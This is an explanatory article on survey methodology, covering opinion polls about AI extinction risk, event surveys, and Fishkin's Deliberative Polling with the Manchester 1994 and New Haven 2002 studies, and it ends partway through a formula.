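# Deliberative Polling and Event Surveys as Measures of Public Views on AI Risk

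## What a survey about AI risk can be trying to measure

The American political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling as a method of public consultation. Researchers survey a random sample of a population, give the participants balanced information, access to competing experts and time for discussion, and then ask them the same questions again. An event survey is more modest. The organisers of a talk or debate question whoever attends, before and after the event. Researchers have used both methods to study how people respond to arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

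Deliberative polls and event surveys often measure different things, although their results look similar because both give before and after figures. An ordinary opinion poll about AI measures something different from either.

### What ordinary polls record

Many Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published a week later, reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. The polling centre AP-NORC conducted the 2,140 interviews for that second poll between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points.

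Both organisations use a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being drawn. Interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll ring randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. AP-NORC uses a standing panel. According to its *Survey Methodology* (2026), recruiters draw households at random from a national list and then approach them by post, email, telephone or a visit. People cannot volunteer to join. Because the researchers know the chances of selection, they can calculate the margin of sampling error, which expresses how far the sample is likely to differ from the population by chance alone. The margin does not cover errors caused by people refusing to take part or by leading questions.

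Question wording can matter a great deal. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, 32 points lower than Quinnipiac's figure for AI. Anyone who expects AI to end the human race should also expect a technology to do so, and on that logic the broader question should have drawn the higher figure. The most likely reason it didn't is that Quinnipiac asked whether AI could potentially threaten survival, which is easier to agree with, although two separate polls can differ for other reasons too. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that results in this field depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

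Many of the answers also seem to rest on little thought. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in May and June 2026, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). These figures are only suggestive, because a voter could coherently hold both positions, for instance by believing that no politician can do anything about the risk. More directly, 24% of the adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from June and July, had heard little or nothing about AI.

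Fishkin (2006), in *Strategies of Public Consultation*, gives two reasons to expect shallow answers on any complicated subject. The first is what the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. A single vote among millions changes almost nothing, so voters have little incentive to spend time becoming informed. The second is that people dislike admitting they don't know, so they make up an opinion on the spot. Researchers call these opinions non-attitudes. In the best-known demonstration, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about the fictional "Public Affairs Act of 1975", and large percentages offered an opinion on it. When the Washington Post revived the question twenty years later, it told half the sample that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and the other half that the Republican Congress did, so respondents could judge the repeal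 only by who supported it.

Something similar could be happening with AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that concern has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals may have taken a cue from their own side or read more about the subject, but the percentages alone cannot show which.

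### Four quantities

A researcher who is dissatisfied with first reactions has to decide what to measure instead. Four quantities are easily confused:

- what the public thinks now (current opinion);
- what the public would think if it were well informed (considered opinion);
- what an event did to the answers of the people who attended it;
- what the same event would do to people who did not attend.

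Current opinion matters to anyone who wants to predict an election or a public reaction. Opinions based on little information are still real, and a good poll measures them well.

Considered opinion is what a person thinks after information, opposing arguments and discussion. It can differ greatly from current opinion. Fishkin describes a national Deliberative Poll on American foreign policy, broadcast in 2003, whose participants arrived wanting to cut or abolish foreign aid. Only 18% of them knew that aid made up 1% or less of the federal budget. By the end, 64% knew, and a majority wanted to increase aid. Fishkin acknowledges that such a result is counterfactual, since the public as a whole will almost never become that informed. The argument for collecting it anyway is that it gives the public a recommendation from people like them who have looked into the matter.

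The other two quantities are effects, and an effect can be large or small whatever people believed to begin with. They also differ from considered opinion, which matters for AI risk because many events on the subject present one case, by one speaker. Even if such a talk would raise a national survey result by ten points, the result might not end up ten points higher once people had also heard the other side.

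### Fishkin's classification

Fishkin sorts methods of public consultation by two questions: who takes part, and what kind of opinion the organisers collect. Dreksler and colleagues divide surveys in much the same way, by whom to ask and what to ask them. On the second question, Fishkin distinguishes raw opinion from refined opinion. Opinion is refined if people have weighed a wide range of competing views, sincerely argued and backed by reasonably accurate information, and raw otherwise. Combining these two kinds of opinion with four ways of choosing participants gives eight types of consultation.

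| | Self-selected | Non-random sample | Random sample | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw opinion | Call-in and website polls | Some polls | Most polls | Referendums |
| Refined opinion | Discussion groups | Citizens' juries | Deliberative Polls | "Deliberation Day" |

Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to be in the sample, for reasons that may be related to their views. The crudest example is a poll that a radio programme or website opens to anyone who wants to respond. Fishkin cites Time magazine's vote on the person of the century. Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, won every category by a wide margin, including greatest entertainer, because people in Turkey had organised to vote for him. Self-selected groups can also deliberate seriously. The National Issues Forums in the United States bring volunteers together in churches and schools for hours of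 moderated discussion with balanced briefing materials. Fishkin considers this real deliberation but says the conclusions represent only the participants.

Audience surveys about AI belong in the self-selected column, where distortion can be severe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction was 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. An event's row in the table depends on what happens at it. A debate with two capable sides and time for discussion produces something close to refined opinion, but even a good lecture by an advocate does not meet Fishkin's definition.

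The second column covers samples that try to resemble the population without random selection. Many online polls now use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys, from which the pollster picks or weights a sample. Weighting means counting some respondents more heavily so that the totals match the population on chosen traits. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,007 likely voters over web panels in June for *AI Toplines* (2026) and weighted them by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether they passed attention checks. This corrects for problems such as a shortage of older voters, but not for a surplus of people who enjoy answering questions about technology, because interest in technology is not among the traits. Fishkin, writing about an earlier online panel, argued that weighting volunteers is fundamentally different from approaching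 people first.

Citizens' juries, in the same column, give perhaps 12 or 18 people several days or longer to deliberate. Fishkin objects partly because the groups are small and partly because organisers usually don't record the information needed to compare people who agreed to take part with those who did not.

Conventional polls, such as Quinnipiac's, measure raw opinion in a random sample, while Deliberative Polls measure refined opinion in such a sample. The last column extends both kinds of opinion to the whole electorate, through referendums or Deliberation Day, a national holiday for political discussion that Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed.

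A Deliberative Poll still involves some self-selection, because it asks people to give up a weekend and some of those invited decline. Unlike at a public meeting, those who decline have already answered the first questionnaire, so researchers can check whether their views differed from those of the people who came.

### The arithmetic of before and after

Who takes part is only half of the difficulty. When an audience changes its answers, some of the change may have nothing to do with the event. Call the audience's average answer before the event B and its average afterwards A. Call N the average that the same people would have given at the time of the second survey if the event had never taken place. Then:

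A − B = (A − N) + (N − B)

In words, the observed change equals the effect of the event on the people who attended, plus the effect of whatever else would have changed their answers. This is true by definition, but nobody can observe N, and a survey of only the audience provides only A and B.

Several things can make N differ from B. News may break between the surveys. Answering a question once may also set people thinking, so that they answer differently the second time (a testing effect). Fishkin makes a related point about standing panels, whose members pay more attention to public affairs because they expect questions.

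Annenberg Public Policy Center data show how large this background change can be. The centre interviewed 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, without holding any event for them in between. Their opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 percentage points. If they had all attended a lecture on data centres in April, the rise would have looked like an effect of the lecture. Other answers changed less. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. Individual answers about AI's impact still changed more than the average did. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that respondents kept exactly the same relative positions. When both surveys take place on a single evening, news has little time to change people's answers, but a testing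 effect can easily occur.

The standard remedy is a control group: comparable people who answer both surveys but do not take part in the event. If their average moves from B′ to A′, researchers can use that movement as a stand-in for N − B and subtract it:

estimated effect = (A − B) − (A′ − B′)

The difference in differences is the change in the attendees' answers minus the change in the control group's. It measures the event's effect correctly only if the control group changed as much as the attendees would have without the event. Allocating places by lot makes that likely, but comparing an audience of enthusiasts with a sample of the general public does not, because enthusiasts may react differently to the same news.

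A control group does not remove demand effects, in which attendees sense what the organiser hopes to find and answer accordingly. The event causes that change in answers, so it stays in the estimate even if nobody's beliefs have moved. The average can also shift through attrition, the loss of people who answer one survey and not the other. If the sceptics in an audience leave without filling in the second form, the average will rise although no one has changed their mind. A and B therefore have to describe the same people.

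Fishkin describes these concerns using two terms that the methodologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley made standard. Internal validity is confidence that the treatment caused the change, and external validity is confidence that the result holds for a wider population. A laboratory experiment on college students may have high internal validity and very little external validity, while the reverse is true of a conventional poll.

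### An invented example

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults. On average, the 1,000 who follow AI news closely put the chance of extinction at 50%, and the other 9,000 put it at 10%. The average for the whole town is 14%.

The library hosts a talk by an author who thinks extinction is likely. Two hundred people sign up for 100 seats, and 160 of them follow AI news. The librarian allocates the seats by lottery and asks all 200 people to complete a survey before the talk and again a week after it. By chance, the winners and losers each include 80 followers of AI news and 20 others, and both groups start with an average answer of 42%. A week after the talk, the winners average 50% and the losers, who have seen some alarming headlines in the meantime, average 45%. The winners' average rose by 8 points, but 3 of those would have happened without the talk, so the talk raised attendees' answers by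 5 points.

That is a sound measure of the event's effect on the people who attended, but 42% is three times too high as an estimate of the town's views.

The 5 points don't carry over to everyone else either. Perhaps the talk moved the followers, who had heard the arguments before, by only 3 points and the others by 13. The average shift would be 5 points in an audience of 80 followers and 20 others, but 12 in the town as a whole. The librarian could calculate the town's average by splitting the results into the two groups and reweighting them, but only by assuming that the thousands who stayed at home would react like the 20 people who chose to attend a talk on a subject they did not follow.

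Suppose a polling firm surveys a random sample of 1,000 of the town's adults before the talk and again a week after it. The first survey gives a figure close to 14%, which is a very good estimate of current opinion. But the firm learns almost nothing about the talk's effect, because only about ten people in its sample will have attended, and any change in the average will mostly reflect the headlines.

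Neither the librarian nor the firm has found out what the town's residents would think if they were well informed, because the audience heard only one side and the firm's sample heard neither. To find out, someone would have to present both sides to a random sample like the firm's and give the participants time to debate them.

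## The first Deliberative Poll: Manchester, 1994

Fishkin proposed the Deliberative Poll in the Atlantic Monthly in August 1988, according to Participedia, an online library of public participation projects. The first one took place almost six years later. On Friday 15 April 1994, 301 people from across Britain arrived in Manchester for a weekend of discussion about rising crime and what to do about it. Channel 4 and The Independent newspaper sponsored the event. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions* (2002), gave a full account of it, having designed it themselves. Organisers have since used the method more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, by the count in Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*

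### The steps and their purposes

The National Centre for Social Research, which ran the survey, drew names from the electoral registers of all of Britain except the north of Scotland. It picked 40 parliamentary constituencies at random, then a polling district in each, and then individual electors. Random selection meant that interviewers did not choose whom to interview. In the quota samples that most British media polls used at the time, interviewers chose the individuals themselves to fill set numbers for each age, sex or class.

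Interviewers questioned 869 people face to face, a response rate of 74%, and also gave them a form to fill in with all the questions about crime policy. The interviewers invited them to Manchester only at the end, so the first answers came from people who were not yet preparing for a debate.

The invitation offered £50, a free weekend in a good hotel, a tour of the Granada television studios and the chance to question politicians on camera. Staff also made many phone calls to people who were undecided about coming. Such inducements help to bring in people who would not otherwise spend a weekend on crime policy, as well as the enthusiasts who would attend an ordinary public meeting.

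Those who accepted received a booklet that set out the main proposals political leaders were discussing, with arguments for and against. The booklet offsets people's habit of mostly reading and hearing things they already agree with. In the weeks beforehand, the prospect of the weekend also led many participants to follow the news about crime more closely and discuss it with family and friends.

In Manchester the organisers divided the participants at random into 20 groups of about 15. Random assignment brings together people who would rarely talk politics with one another. Each group had a trained moderator and met for five and a half hours in total. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) describes the moderator's job as encouraging shy members, restraining talkative ones and making sure the group covers all the main arguments in the booklet.

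Participants then questioned panels of experts for three hours on Saturday and Members of Parliament from the Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat parties for two hours on Sunday. Because the panels answer questions instead of giving speeches, participants have some control over what they find out. They also hear rivals answer the same question, which makes it harder to ignore the side they dislike.

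Before going home, everyone filled in the same form again. The organisers of a Deliberative Poll don't ask for a joint verdict, and they discourage shows of hands. A participant who still disagrees with everyone else in the group at the end of the weekend can record that in private.

### Who came, what they learned and what they thought afterwards

Of the 869 people interviewed, 35% came to Manchester. They made up roughly a quarter of the original sample, which also included people who were never interviewed.

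The participants were much like the people who stayed at home. Luskin and colleagues compared the two groups on 102 items, from age and class to views on sentencing, and found statistically significant differences on 14. Chance alone would produce about five, so the groups did differ, but mostly by small amounts. On stiffer sentences, for example, both groups averaged 4.18 on a five-point scale. The main exception was knowledge, since on five of eight factual questions the participants were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer before the event.

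Those eight questions were statements to mark true or false. Four concerned the legal system, and the average share of correct answers to these rose from 53.3% to 71.4% during the event. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 49.7% to 80.0%, and the share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20.3% to 58.0%. General political knowledge did not improve. Those two statements about prisoners were the only true ones among the eight, so part of the rise may reflect a greater readiness to answer "true". That can't explain all of it, because the share who correctly marked a statement about jury trials as false also rose, from 58.3% to 68.0%.

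The average opinion also changed by a statistically significant amount on 35 of 52 questions about crime and crime policy. The table gives some of the averages that changed and two that did not, on a scale from 1 (strongest opposition) to 5 (strongest support).

| Proposal or opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 |
| Give stiffer sentences generally | 4.18 | 3.79 |
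| Keep the right to silence under police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 |
| Let the court hear that a suspect stayed silent | 3.39 | 2.96 |
| Let on-duty police carry guns | 2.67 | 2.36 |
| Only warn a child caught burgling for the first time | 3.24 | 3.60 |
| Have parents spend more time with their children | 4.37 | 4.61 |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 |

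The fall of 0.49 on sending more offenders to prison is about what would result if half the participants had moved one step down the scale and the rest had not moved. Participants lost some of their faith in prison and became more protective of suspects' rights. But large majorities still wanted the death penalty back, and the average on stiffer sentences remained well above the midpoint.

Support for fighting crime by reducing unemployment and poverty also fell, from 3.10 to 2.35 on a four-point score, while support for remedies involving parents and schools rose. Luskin and colleagues are less sure of the fall, because only two questions dealt with economic causes.

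Individual answers changed more than the averages show. The average view of the death penalty hardly changed, but 42% of participants gave a different answer the second time. Some of that must be random variation in the answers of people without firm opinions. The Manchester poll had no control group, so news or a testing effect could account for part of the change in the averages, although Luskin and colleagues knew of no obvious media coverage that would explain it.

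### What the result is supposed to show

Before the first national Deliberative Poll in the United States, in January 1996, Fishkin explained the idea in the Christian Science Monitor article *New Kind of Poll Aims to Create an 'Authentic Public Voice'*. He said that ordinary polls model "what the public is thinking when it is not thinking", while a Deliberative Poll models the opinions people would hold if they had a proper opportunity to think.

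The Manchester result is an estimate of what British voters would think if they considered the issue carefully, not a forecast of their opinions. It didn't show that they were about to demand shorter prison sentences, because nearly all of them would still know as little about prisons as before.

Luskin and colleagues also caution that a few weeks of extra reading and two days of discussion cannot make up for a lifetime of inattention, so the final averages are the views of a better informed public, not a perfectly informed one. The direction of change may therefore deserve more weight than the final level. On this reading, the Manchester results suggest that a better informed public would want less use of prison than the British public did in 1994, though they don't establish exactly how much less.

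Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* gives one reason to care about opinions that most people don't hold, which is that untested opinions carry a "deliberative discount". They are real, but they may reflect little more than headlines. The discount no longer applies if they hold up after people seriously engage with opposing arguments. On this view, a Deliberative Poll can be informative even when opinions don't change. Support for the death penalty in Manchester held up after a weekend of argument, which makes it harder to dismiss as a reflex.

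The average answers in Manchester moved on two-thirds of the questions. If information and argument caused the movement, it is good evidence against two arguments that some political scientists make for thinking the exercise unnecessary. One is that people use shortcuts, such as the position of a trusted party, to reach much the same opinions they would hold if well informed. The other is that individual mistakes cancel out across a large population. If either were true, the averages should have stayed roughly where they were.

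The case for treating the result as the public's considered opinion rests on three premises:

1. The participants stand for the public, both in the opinions they start with and in how they respond to new information.
2. The materials and speakers give a balanced and reasonably accurate account of the issue.
3. Opinions change because of the reasons and facts that participants meet.

If all of this holds, the public as a whole would have changed its views in roughly the same way under the same conditions. If the participants are unusual, the result applies only to them. If the account is slanted, the result partly reflects that slant. If people are just going along with those around them, their final answers are no more considered than their first ones.

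### Attendance and artificiality

Two-thirds of the people interviewed for the Manchester poll did not attend, but their initial opinions about crime differed little from those of the people who did. Fishkin and Luskin report similarly small differences elsewhere, with participants tending to be slightly older, better educated and more interested in the topic than those who stay away. Luskin and colleagues also argue that starting with better informed people should make the measured effect too small, since they have less left to learn.

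It is harder to know whether those who stayed away would have *reacted* in the same way. The political scientist David Sanders raises this problem in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (2012), a study of Europolis. This Deliberative Poll brought 348 citizens of the European Union (EU) to Brussels in 2009 to discuss immigration and climate change. People willing to give up a weekend to argue about politics may be more open to changing their minds than people who are not. Sanders points out that nobody can test this directly without getting the unwilling to attend.

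Researchers can test this premise indirectly. Sanders weighted the Europolis participants by gender, education and interest in politics so that they resembled a comparison sample of people who had not attended. The estimated effect on sympathy for immigrants, measured on a 0–10 scale, barely changed, from 0.38 points to 0.41. In Manchester, Luskin and colleagues found that age, class, education and similar characteristics predicted almost nothing about how far people's opinions moved. If graduates and early school-leavers respond alike, having slightly too many graduates matters little. Neither check covers unmeasured traits such as open-mindedness, so the premise is more secure for the participants' starting opinions than for their reactions.

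Another complaint is that the poll is artificial, since people do not normally form opinions in a hotel with a television crew nearby. Fishkin can accept this, because the point is to find out what people think in conditions that everyday life does not provide. The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises the related objection that if participants change their minds, many people outside the room will disagree with them and won't feel represented. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, a more recent article from Fishkin's research group, replies that the sample was drawn from that same public, so the result describes what the people outside would also think under good conditions. This is a fair defence of the poll as a measurement, but a weaker reason for someone who never heard the arguments to accept the outcome.

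### Who decides what is balanced

The Independent drafted the Manchester booklet and supplied the moderators, with help from the Kettering Foundation, the American organisation behind the National Issues Forums. Later organisers have typically appointed an advisory board of people with a stake in the issue to check the document for accuracy and balance. The board often also oversees the choice of panellists. The Christian Science Monitor reported that a bipartisan committee was to approve the materials for the American poll of 1996.

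A board of rivals is a sensible safeguard, because a booklet on crime that politicians from opposing parties all accept is probably not grossly unfair to any of them. But a board mainly protects the interests of its members. The Manchester booklet covered the proposals that political leaders were discussing, so an idea without a prominent backer had little chance of being included. Equal space is also a poor guide to fairness when the evidence mostly favours one side, and balance is even harder to achieve when experts disagree about whether a danger exists at all, as they do over the risk of human extinction from AI.

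True statements can also tilt a debate, so the choice of facts needs as much scrutiny as their accuracy. The two facts that Manchester participants learned best, the size of Britain's prison population and its number of life sentences, both support the case against sending more people to prison. A supporter of prison might have preferred them to learn how many offenders commit new crimes while serving community sentences. The questionnaire tested only a handful of facts, so this doesn't show that the booklet was slanted.

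Sanders's worry extends beyond the documents to the organisers, who are usually liberal-minded academics and like-minded collaborators. However hard they try to be neutral, their outlook may influence the participants. Europolis was held on the outskirts of Brussels with European Community funding, and its participants became more favourable to the EU, although the EU was not one of the two topics. Their average rating of it rose from 4.68 to 4.99 out of 10, while the rating among people who had not attended rose only from 4.47 to 4.53.

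This suspicion is serious, but some of the evidence does not fit it. Sanders notes that an earlier EU-wide Deliberative Poll, which focused on Turkey's entry to the EU, produced no comparable rise in enthusiasm for the EU. Left-leaning hosts are also unlikely to have wanted the mix of results in Manchester. Participants became more liberal on prison and suspects' rights, but they also became more supportive of firm school discipline and less interested in reducing poverty, and support for the death penalty did not change.

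Luskin and colleagues also cite eight American Deliberative Polls on electricity supply. The results were broadly the same even though the participants were different each time and the expert panels only partly overlapped, so one persuasive speaker is unlikely to explain them. The polls could still share a slant, because the organisers used much the same design and almost identical questionnaires throughout. As a better test, Sanders recommends holding otherwise identical events and varying how the organisers present them.

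### Conformity, polarisation and domination

Even with a fair booklet, flawed group discussions could produce poor results. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that groups tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, because most of the arguments their members hear come from that side. Other critics fear that people will conform, or that confident, privileged members will sway the rest.

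Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, looked for all of these effects in 21 Deliberative Polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. They placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. For each group and issue, let m₁ and m₂ be the group's average before and after the discussion, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely its members' opinions are spread. The definitions are then:

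- **Homogenisation** is s₁ − s₂, which is positive if members end up closer together.
- **Polarisation** is m₂ − m₁ for a group that starts above 0.5 and m₁ − m₂ for one that starts below it. It is positive if the group moves towards the nearer extreme.
- **Domination** is m₂ − m₁ if the group's advantaged members start above its average and m₁ − m₂ if they start below. It is positive if the group moves towards the side where those members began. "Advantaged" means male, better educated or better paid.

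Homogenisation occurred in 59.5% of the 2,601 combinations of group and issue, though on average the spread shrank by only 0.013. Groups polarised in 45.4% of cases, but the average movement was 0.022 towards the middle. Domination occurred in 45% to 49% of cases, depending on the kind of advantage. These effects are very small. If just five people in a group of 20 each moved a tenth of the way along the scale in the same direction, the group's average would change by 0.025. Participants did change their opinions, however, with individual answers moving by an average of 0.2.

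Fishkin and Luskin have a stake in the method, as both helped to develop it and their research centre has received fees from its trademark. Still, there are many groups and the definitions are clear. The explanation is plausible too. Participants don't have to reach an agreement, they answer in private, and random assignment gives most groups a mixture of views. The finding may not extend to juries or committees, which do have to agree.

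These averages could easily miss the influence of a charismatic panellist who pushes every group in the same direction. Groups already on the panellist's side would polarise and the others would moderate, so the two effects would tend to cancel out. Something like this common movement took place in Manchester, where all 20 groups became more favourable to tackling the social causes of crime, such as lax discipline in schools, and none became more favourable to strengthening the police.

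The cause was therefore probably something all the groups shared. It could have been the quality of the arguments, but it could also have been the booklet, the panels or the general atmosphere. The evidence on groups is therefore a good reply to Sunstein but not to Sanders.

### Whether reasons changed people's minds

If learning changed opinions, the people who learned most should have changed most. Luskin and colleagues combined the Manchester policy questions into five scales and found this pattern on four. They discarded one badly worded factual question and counted correct answers to the other seven. Participants who had all seven right at the end of the weekend moved 7 to 10 points further on a 100-point scale than those who had none right, and in the same direction as the sample as a whole. A participant's group mattered less, with a difference of about 4 points between the groups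 with the lowest and highest starting averages.

The weak point is the measure of learning, which records what people knew at the end rather than how much they had learned. The researchers chose it because someone who starts with seven correct answers on a seven-question test cannot improve their score, however much they learn over the weekend. But they also report that knowledge *before* the event predicts opinion change just as well. The figures therefore show that well-informed people changed their minds most, though they don't quite show that becoming informed caused the change.

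Sanders had even less success linking the two at Europolis. He examined eight attitudes and a range of possible influences, including gains in knowledge, the quality of the group discussion, pressure to conform, and how useful participants had found the documents, the experts, the politicians and each other. Four of the 72 possible effects were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce three or four. One of the four was in the opposite direction to the one expected. Using final knowledge instead of knowledge gains, as in the Manchester analysis, made almost no difference. Sanders concludes that the change in opinion was real but almost entirely unexplained.

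That result is less damaging than it first appears, because some of the measures were crude. The project had the resources to analyse what was said in only seven of the 25 groups, so Sanders relied on participants' own ratings of the discussion. He also judged the strength of arguments by how useful participants said they had found each source. But a good argument can change a person's mind without leading them to rate the speaker highly, and they may not remember where they heard it. Still, the claim that reasons changed participants' minds needs evidence, and Europolis provides very little. Smets and Isernia, who also analysed Europolis, found that people's existing leanings influenced their changes in attitude more than a purely deliberative account would predict.

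Researchers can also look for reasoning in the consistency among a person's attitudes, which political scientists call constraint. Someone who has thought about crime should hold views on sentencing, prisons and rehabilitation that fit together. In *A different take on the deliberative poll*, Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005) observed that researchers had neglected constraint and concentrated almost entirely on changes in the answers to individual questions. They used five British Deliberative Polls from the 1990s to study whether the process increases constraint.

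Fishkin and Luskin report that after deliberation, participants' policy preferences tend to follow more closely from their values and factual beliefs. This is expected if people were working out what their values imply, and harder to explain by a desire to please the organisers. It is some evidence that reasons influenced participants' views, though it does not show which reasons mattered or where participants came across them.

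Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that they treat everything from the invitation to the final questionnaire as a single treatment, including the booklet, weeks of conversation at home, the group discussions, the experts and the politicians. Nobody can tell from the Manchester results how much each part contributed. People who read the booklet carefully and stayed at home might have changed their minds almost as much.

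## Control groups in two American Deliberative Polls

The Manchester poll had no control group, and its organisers studied the experience as a whole without separating the effects of its parts. Two later polls in the United States addressed these problems differently. Researchers used a lottery to isolate the effect of the discussions in a 2002 poll in the region around New Haven, Connecticut. America in One Room brought a national sample of voters to Dallas in 2019, and researchers surveyed both these participants and a separate control group for more than a year.

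### Quasi control groups

Some organisers had compared their participants with other people before 2002. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, call these comparison groups "quasi control groups" and describe two kinds. The first consists of members of the original sample who declined to attend, whom interviewers ask the same questions again. The second is a fresh random sample interviewed at about the time the event ends.

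Either kind of control group can reveal a change of opinion across the whole public. If a prison scandal had broken just before the Manchester weekend, people at home would have reacted too, though perhaps less strongly than the participants, since people who turn down a weekend of political discussion may pay less attention to the news. A fresh sample includes some people who would have accepted, along with others who would not. Its members also answer only once, so their answers cannot show any testing effect like the one that may be present in the participants' second answers.

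A randomised control group avoids these problems. Researchers find people who are willing to attend and choose at random which of them do. The two groups then differ only by chance, even in traits such as open-mindedness that the questionnaire does not measure. The appendix to *Means, Motive & Opportunity in Becoming Informed about Politics* describes a study of this type. Of the people who agreed to take part in some way, 73% said they were willing and able to attend a session. The researchers randomly assigned 72% of those people to a discussion, 11% to receive information only and 17% to a control group. They separately randomised the people who would not attend between information and control, so the discussion group's controls were all people who had also been willing to attend.

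Sending willing people home is a drawback for a Deliberative Poll because it removes them from the sample whose considered opinion the organisers want to measure. The New Haven researchers found a way to hold a lottery without turning anyone away.

### The New Haven lottery

The researchers interviewed a random sample of 1,032 people by telephone and invited them to a weekend of discussion from 1 to 3 March 2002. Of these, 133 (13%) came, compared with 35% in Manchester. Each participant received $200 at the end. Participants were somewhat better educated than the people who stayed away and more likely to live in New Haven itself.

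Participants discussed two local issues. One was whether the regional airport should keep its passenger service as it was, expand it or end it. The other was whether a town should keep all the tax revenue from new businesses or share some of it with its neighbours. Sharing could be voluntary, encouraged by state incentives, or required by the state.

The organisers divided the participants at random into 16 small groups and then drew lots for the order of discussion. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. In each session, participants also questioned a panel of experts and advocates. On Sunday everyone returned to both issues.

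Participants answered the questions three times: in the first telephone interview, on paper after the first session, and on paper at the end of the weekend. The second set of answers makes this an experiment. By then every participant had accepted the invitation, received a booklet on both issues, lived through the same weeks of local news and switched from telephone to paper. The only systematic difference was which issue they had just discussed, so each half could serve as the control group for the other. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes the experiment as the first rigorous randomised test of Deliberative Polling.

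Airport expansion had received much more publicity than revenue sharing. In the year before the poll, the region's most widely read daily newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Participants also started out knowing more about the airport. In the first interview they correctly answered 38.6% of the factual questions about it and 25.4% of those about revenue sharing, although there were only two questions on each.

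### What moved on each issue

The researchers scored opinions on both issues from −1 to 1. For revenue sharing, 1 means strong support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing and strong opposition to full local control, and −1 means the reverse. For the airport, 1 means strong support for expanding the service and strong opposition to ending it.

| Issue | Discussed first | First interview | After first session | End of weekend |
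|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | Revenue sharing | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Revenue sharing | Airport | −0.074 | −0.086 | 0.232 |
| Airport | Airport | 0.500 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Airport | Revenue sharing | 0.577 | 0.493 | 0.526 |

On revenue sharing, the people who had discussed the issue moved from favouring local control to favouring sharing, a change of 0.313. Those who had not yet discussed it barely moved. After their own discussion in the afternoon, they moved 0.318 towards sharing and nearly matched the first group. Each group shifted by about the same amount just after discussing the issue, which makes the change hard to attribute to anything else.

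This result is relevant to the suspicion that people who only read the Manchester booklet at home would have changed their minds almost as much. In New Haven, the participants who discussed the airport first also had the booklet on revenue sharing, but their average opinion of revenue sharing did not change. Their share of correct answers on the subject rose only from 27.3% to 33.6%, while it rose from 23.5% to 64.0% among those who had discussed it. Many of them may not have read that part carefully, so the experiment does not rule out that a careful reader would have changed their mind without discussing it.

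Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) tested the effect of thinking alone more directly. With the help of two sitting US senators, they recruited several hundred constituents to consider immigration reform. They randomly assigned each person to discuss the issue online, deliberate alone, or only receive information. On several measures, discussion brought greater benefits than deliberating alone.

The airport results are less clear. Support for expansion fell by 0.168 among people who had discussed the airport and by 0.085 among those who had not. Farrar and colleagues think most of the change came before the weekend, as participants read the booklet and talked to family, friends and co-workers. They attribute the contrast between the issues to the airport's year of news coverage. After that much publicity, people have either heard most of the arguments or settled on a view, so a weekend has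 less effect. Earlier Deliberative Polls had also tended to produce smaller changes on prominent issues.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives it only modest support. The difference between the two halves of the sample on the airport was 0.083, and the published standard errors imply a 95% margin of error of about ±0.19. So the discussion may have had no effect on opinions about the airport, or an effect nearly as large as the one on revenue sharing. The two issues also differ in many ways besides publicity. For example, an airport is easier to picture than a tax formula.

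The researchers also tested whether discussion makes a group's preferences easier to combine into a decision. Majority voting can produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Suppose a third of voters rank three options x, y, z, another third rank them y, z, x, and the rest rank them z, x, y. Then two-thirds prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x. This cannot happen if preferences are single-peaked, which means the options can be placed along a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side.

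Real groups never fit this pattern perfectly, so Farrar and colleagues measured how close they came:

S = m / n

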